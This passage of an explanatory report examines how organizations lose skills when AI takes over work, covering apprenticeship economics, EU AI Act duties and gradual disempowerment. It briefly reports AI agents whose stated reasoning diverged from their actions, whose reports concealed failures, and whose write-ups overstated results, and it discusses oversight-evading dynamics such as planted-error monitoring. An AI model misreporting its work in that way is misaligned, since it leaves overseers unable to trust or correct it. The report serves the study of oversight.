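The pilots in Casner's study had kept their hand-flying skills better than their mental skills, so the 2013 advice protected the skills that had declined least. In 2022 the FAA issued broader guidance that also covers monitoring the aircraft's path, which is closer to the mental work that automation takes away from pilots.

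### Proposals for keeping skills when AI does the work

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind describe how AI agents and people could assign tasks to one another. They suggest that such a system should occasionally give people tasks that an AI would otherwise do, solely as deliberate practice to maintain their skills. This would make the system slightly less efficient. They also suggest that experts who check AI work should have to write out their reasons, or list the ways the work could fail.

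Tomašev and colleagues want the AI system to track each newcomer's progress and assign tasks slightly beyond what that person can already do. It would provide templates and partial solutions at first, then gradually withdraw them. The researchers prefer this to having juniors watch an AI work. TSMC's American trainees complained that they mostly watched in Taiwan, which supports that preference.

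Nobody has reported a trial of the whole scheme, but researchers have tested something like parts of it. In a school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues, hints did no detectable harm, which supports giving learners partial help. The trial doesn't show that a company could choose the right tasks for each employee or would accept the slower work.

Hospitals have not properly tested whether regular work without AI preserves doctors' skills, because the Japanese and Polish colonoscopy studies included no doctors who always used AI. The CPR trial suggests that practice must be frequent to work well.

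As a rough example, suppose a team of 20 people, each costing $100,000 a year, practices by working without AI one day in 20. Even if they produced nothing useful on those days, the practice would cost $100,000 a year. If the team has a 5% yearly chance of losing its AI system, then under the decision rule the practice is worthwhile when it avoids at least $2 million in rebuilding costs, a full year's pay for the team. The real cost would be lower because people still get some work done without AI. Practice may also help them notice the system's mistakes while it is running, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

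The EU's AI Act requires companies to take measures to give staff who use AI a sufficient understanding of it. This duty has applied since 2 February 2025, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training.

Stricter duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Their makers must design them so that people can understand their limits and override or stop them. Organizations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

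The oversight duties therefore have no track record yet. They also include little about how people should stay competent. The Act warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, but it does not require overseers to practice the work without AI or employers to measure how well overseers could do it. A company could train its overseers once, document the course, and still end up like the Finnish accounting firm, whose staff no longer understood the reports they sent out.

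## How far the industrial evidence applies to AI

Most of the evidence on lost capabilities comes from shipyards, weapons plants, chip factories and drug makers, while AI mostly takes over office work, so applying that evidence to AI is an argument by analogy. In industry, organizations that stopped doing a kind of work lost the people who could do it, often without noticing, and needed years and outside help to recover. Organizations are now handing mental work to AI, so they should expect similar trouble if they want to take it back.

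The industrial evidence applies to AI only to the extent that the same causes are at work in both cases. An insurance office depends on skilled people as much as a submarine yard does, but it doesn't need a dry dock. AI could also lead every firm in an industry worldwide to give up a skill within the same few years, and no shipyard has yet had to recover a skill in those conditions.

### Little plant and many records

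Much of the time and money in the industrial cases went into buildings and machines. The new Fogbank factory opened a year late, and Aurobindo spent about $300 million on its penicillin plant. A team that writes reports or checks insurance claims needs mainly computers, which its employer still has after handing the work to AI. The Finnish accounting firm could start working in spreadsheets as soon as it dropped its program. Needing little equipment shortens a recovery, but the firm's accountants were still relearning the work two years later.

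Office workers also leave emails, case files, spreadsheets and code behind when they go. An AI agent can log every step it takes, which is far more than the makers of Fogbank wrote down. But records mostly show what people decided, and rarely which options they rejected or why a figure looked suspicious.

Records that AI produces can also mislead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions and their reports concealed failures. A trainee who studied such records could learn a plausible but false account of how to do the work. Files from cases that people handled, with the reasons for their decisions, would probably be more useful for teaching.

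### AI as the teacher

Industrial organizations trying to regain an ability often struggled to find anyone willing to teach it, and TSMC's willingness to teach in Arizona was unusual. An AI system that does a task can usually also explain it, to any number of learners at any hour. If such lessons worked well, an organization with access to AI would always have a source from which to relearn an ability it had handed over.

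The evidence for this is thin. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (2026) describes a course on multi-agent AI systems that its developers built with AI's help. All three people who studied only its materials passed a professional exam set by Nvidia. This is weak evidence because there were only three learners and no comparison group, and because an exam mostly tests knowledge that is already written down. The trial in which people practiced empathetic replies with an AI coach was much larger, but it covered only one skill.

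AI may also do a job in a way that people can't copy. A system might compare a contract with ten thousand others in a few minutes, while a lawyer has to know which clauses to read first. Even an accurate explanation of the system's method might not teach the lawyer how to do the work.

How much AI can help an organization take work back also depends on the reason, and AI can help most when the problem is mildest. If the organization's supplier has raised the price, it can keep paying for a few months while the system trains its staff, or switch to a rival system. If it has lost access to AI altogether, or no longer trusts AI's judgment in that field, it needs a human teacher.

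### When everyone gives up the same skill

Nearly every quick recovery in industry depended on people who still had the skill. Barrow had help from Electric Boat, Phoenix had help from TSMC's engineers, and Britain's driver licensing agency hired its contractors' staff. When American companies stopped making displays and image sensors, Asian companies went on making them. Work that people hand to AI does not move to other people, so if a whole profession hands over a task, only AI systems will still have the skill to do it.

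The chance that every firm loses a skill depends on whether firms make the same choice at the same time. Suppose 100 firms use a skill and each has a 10% chance of keeping it. If they decide independently, the chance that none keeps it is about 1 in 38,000. If they all respond to the same prices and advice, so that either every firm keeps the skill or none does, the chance is 90%. Real firms fall somewhere in between, but competition pushes them toward the same choice, as it did with the outsourcing that Pisano and Shih described.

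Most skills will probably still have some human practitioners for a while. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects countries with different political systems to adopt AI at different speeds, so a late adopter could still have experts after others had lost theirs. But those experts could help other countries only if their own country let them teach. Licensing rules can also preserve a skill, as the Coast Guard's did with celestial navigation.

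Depending on AI in general is also less risky than depending on one factory. Several companies sell comparable models, and organizations can run some models on their own computers, so work can continue if one supplier fails. The greater danger is an error that several models share, because without human experts there might be nobody to notice it.

### Price and volume

Price was the main obstacle to bringing drug ingredient production home, and it could be a much bigger one with AI. Aurobindo's penicillin plant got into trouble when its losses were about a fifth of the product's price. Suppose a specialist charges $400 to review a contract and an AI system does it for $4. No company with competitors would go back to the specialist unless a regulator or a customer insisted.

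Companies also take on more work once a machine can do it. An insurer whose staff once examined 2,000 claims a month in detail might use AI to examine all 50,000 it receives. To return the work to people, it would need 25 times as many examiners, or it would have to go back to examining one claim in 25. Even if its old staff returned with their skills intact, there would be too few of them to replace the system.

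Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, warn that independent judgment could become prohibitively difficult to regain. They acknowledge that writing, arithmetic and computers changed mental work without causing a general decline. They argue that AI differs because it takes over weighing evidence and reaching conclusions, the part of the work that expertise depends on. They do not measure how difficult regaining judgment would be, so the warning is a hypothesis.

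These obstacles matter less in an emergency. A hospital that loses its AI system for a week will pay whatever it costs to have doctors read scans, if enough doctors can still read them.

### How juniors pay for their training

In many professions beginners learn by doing routine work for experts. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that firms are reluctant to pay for training in general skills, because a rival can hire the employee afterward, so they earn money from trainees while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If AI does the review, the firm loses the income that paid for the training.

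*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain mathematically. The apprentice has no money and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the master spreads the teaching out and keeps part of what the apprentice produces. AI makes beginners less valuable by doing the simplest work, but it can also make training more valuable by raising the productivity of trained people.

The outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio. In the current version of their paper, this is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

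A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. Suppose a graduate produces 1 unit a year, the interest rate is r, and teaching itself takes no time. Apprentices can leave whenever they like and earn what their current skill is worth. To keep them, the master must release knowledge slowly enough that staying is always worth at least as much as leaving. If training lasts T years and the apprentice earns nothing until it ends, the apprentice's skill after t years is

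x(t) = e^(−r(T − t))

The master keeps everything the apprentice produces during an apprenticeship of T years. At an interest rate of r, each year's output is worth e^(−rT) in today's money, so the total is T × e^(−rT). This is largest when T = 1/r, or ten years at an interest rate of 10%. The apprentice then starts with 1/e, or 37%, of a graduate's skill. AI that can replace only people below that level doesn't affect the bargain. If AI can do more, the apprentice has to start with more skill, and the master has less knowledge left to sell.

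| Skill level AI can replace, as a share of a graduate's | Ratio | Length of training | Master's profit compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 | 10 years | Unchanged |
| 60% | 1.7 | 5.1 years | 17% lower |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2.2 years | 51% lower |

The profit figures are too high because they include everything the apprentice produces, even work that AI could have done. On the other hand, the table assumes that AI doesn't raise graduates' output. If AI could replace people at the 60% level but also doubled a graduate's output, the ratio would rise to 3.3 and training would be more profitable than before.

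In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between the floor and the ceiling of the apprentice's work. He says society would start to lose knowledge if the floor rose faster in most professions. Apprentices could agree to work for lower pay after their training, or governments could offer loans and grants, but both options are expensive. Rayo would prefer universities to teach general principles well enough for graduates to start above the level of AI.

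### Fewer places with the best teachers

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows that automation can do damage even if every junior still has a job. In this model each expert's project requires N units of routine work, of which machines can do I. Beginners do the rest, so each expert who is working takes on N − I beginners, and each beginner eventually becomes as good as their mentor. Because the best experts train several successors each, their methods spread and the least skilled experts drop out. In the long run, output is multiplied in each generation by

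(N − I)^θ

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is larger when exceptional experts are more common. In Ide's illustrative example N is 2.7, I is 1 and θ is 0.5, so output grows by 30% per generation. If machines took over another 0.2 units of routine work, growth would fall to 22%.

Output still rises at first, since machines do the routine work better. The best experts need fewer beginners, and the ones they turn away go to weaker experts, who can now afford to start projects of their own. A smaller share of the next generation would then have learned from the best people, though employment statistics would not show this.

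Beginners would pay to keep their training places, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their skills, because a lender can't repossess skills. They can offer only their labor, which automation has made less valuable. The best experts therefore have no reason to consider what a beginner loses when a place disappears.

The effect reverses if AI saves experts enough time. Suppose an expert who used to run one project with 1.7 beginners can now run two with 1.2 beginners each. That expert now trains 2.4 beginners instead of 1.7, and growth rises to 55% per generation. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, perhaps because supervising people still takes as much attention as before.

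In Ide's model, expertise spreads more slowly, which is a milder result than a profession forgetting how to do its work. The model assumes that beginners learn mainly by working beside an expert. A study Ide cites of software engineers at a large American company gives this assumption some support. The younger engineers received more feedback when they shared an office with experienced colleagues, and they later wrote better code.

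### What has happened to junior jobs

Ide cites five studies from 2024 to 2026 which suggest that employment has been weaker for junior workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. In one of them, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University used American payroll records. They reported in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that companies that had adopted generative AI employed fewer juniors than companies that had not, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more.

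AI may not explain all of this. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, which would also have hurt young applicants in computing. A 2025 study of Danish workers by Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. The study covered only the first two years after ChatGPT appeared, and a drop among beginners might not show up in an average across all ages.

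The studies also don't follow the people who missed out, so they can't test Ide's main prediction. Ide mentions anecdotal reports that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

Even a temporary fall in hiring could cause a shortage of experts years later. Suppose experts need ten years of training and then work for 30, and a profession stops taking trainees for ten years. The number of experts stays the same during those years, because people already in training keep qualifying. It then falls by a third over the ten years after hiring resumes, and takes decades to recover. The shortage would therefore appear only after the easiest time to prevent it had passed.

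### Losing the power to reverse

When a firm wants to take work back from AI, its managers can still order the change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers a society that has also lost the power to order such a change, and argues that this could happen even if no AI system tried to seize control.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and shopping, but also by being needed. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labor, and governments that rely on taxpayers and soldiers have reason to educate them and keep their consent. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, and AI companies could use their wealth to shift laws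 and public opinion in favor of further automation. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible".

Two of the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe apply to ordinary companies. Firms that insist on strict human oversight may lose business to firms that let AI decide. People may also stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. This "anticipatory disinvestment" could cause the skill to decline before AI can replace it. Barrow's suppliers similarly left the submarine business when they no longer expected orders.

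This kind of irreversibility differs from anything in the industrial record. NNSA, the British ministry and Boeing all had money and authority when they decided to regain a capability. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people might still have the skills, or be able to relearn them, but lack the means to use them. Their argument is a chain of reasoning about incentives that depends on AI replacing most human work, and they don't estimate how likely the whole chain is.

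Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, disputes several steps of this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He argues that if wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. Power would become concentrated among a few people, who would have strong reasons to keep it. He thinks AI could disempower them too only if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

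If Davidson is right, the outcome is hardly more reversible for everyone else, because a small group that owned the AI systems could hand work back to people but would have little reason to.

Davidson also argues that a slow problem leaves time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. The industrial record only partly supports this. Slow losses are also easy to miss, as the Finnish accounting firm and the British ministry found, so extra time helps only people who are measuring the loss. Davidson's remaining, more basic objection is that if AI is well aligned and decides better than people do, it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions over. But people who handed them over would be relying on their own judgment of the AI's alignment, which they might be unable to revise later.

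Jedlička objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also resist new technology, organize against it and change their minds, and those reactions can slow or reverse a trend. The union's successful challenge to Commonwealth Bank's job cuts is a small example. Jedlička does not predict that resistance will succeed and lists lock-in among the forces that could shape the outcome.

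### Does a checker need to be able to do the work?

Even if an organization never takes work back from AI, somebody has to judge the results. Whether that person must also be able to do the work depends on whether the results can be tested against measurable requirements. NNSA had such requirements for Fogbank, so it could tell that its new material was faulty long before it could make a good batch. The British ministry had no such test for GEC Marconi's submarine bid, and only people with experience of designing submarines could have told that the price was unrealistic.

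Mathematics is the field where people come closest to being able to check work without skill in the subject. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof precisely enough for a small program to check every step. If Lean accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, regardless of the proof's length or author. People can therefore rely on the result without being able to find the proof or even follow it.

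People still have to decide whether Lean has checked the right statement. For whole numbers from zero up, Lean defines both 3 − 5 and division by zero as 0. Someone who forgets these conventions can write a theorem that is true in Lean but doesn't mean what they intended. If a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so checking it takes much less time, but the checker needs to understand every definition in it.

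Research has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its customers are leaving. A program can confirm that the percentages add up, but not that the agent compared the right groups of customers or considered other explanations, such as a rival's price cut. Only someone who knows how such studies go wrong would think to check these things.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Epoch AI had the human method for comparison, but a company that asked an agent for a new method would have only the write-up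 and its own staff's judgment.

Most work falls between these extremes, and the automatic check covers only part of it:

| Work | What a test can confirm | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Every step is valid | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Software | The code passes its tests | Whether the tests cover what could go wrong |
| Drug ingredient | Purity and strength | Whether the specification includes everything that matters |
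| Accounts | The totals agree | Whether each item is in the right category |
| Research | Calculations are correct | Whether the question, method and conclusion make sense |

For the judgments in the last column, a checker does not need to match AI's speed or be able to finish the job alone. But the checker must be able to recognize results that look right but are wrong, and most people who can do that learned it by doing the work. Training people only to check might be enough in fields with good tests. It would be risky in research, where there is little experience with judges who have never done research themselves.

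### How overseeing AI wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities it requires. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and often stops to ask for permission. People get tired of the requests and approve them without much thought. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at the task they are judging. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced programmers who relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed code was correct because it had passed its tests.

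AI systems add a danger that has no parallel in the industrial cases. Developers often train and evaluate these systems using people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favor confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careless approval even more likely. GEC Marconi might have learned what the British ministry would approve, but it could not have been retrained on millions of the ministry's decisions.

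This position paper relies on indirect evidence: older research into automation, programmers' own accounts and early studies of AI users. Nobody has yet shown the whole loop operating in a deployed system. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for people to assess, while an agent takes actions that people must authorize as it goes. They also argue that expecting better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

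Some of their remedies resemble other proposals for keeping skills, such as regular work without AI. Another is to measure oversight directly by planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches. If one result in 100 contains a real error, an overseer who catches 70% of the planted errors, and does as well with real ones, lets through about three errors in every 1,000 results. An overseer who catches 30% lets through about seven.

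Planted errors have to be hard to recognize as tests, since pilots handled expected emergencies better than unexpected ones. Employers could also misuse the scores to rank staff, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. And planted errors can include only mistakes that somebody at the organization already knows how to make, so they would never include one like AccComp's missing allocations, which occurred in a step that none of its accountants knew existed.
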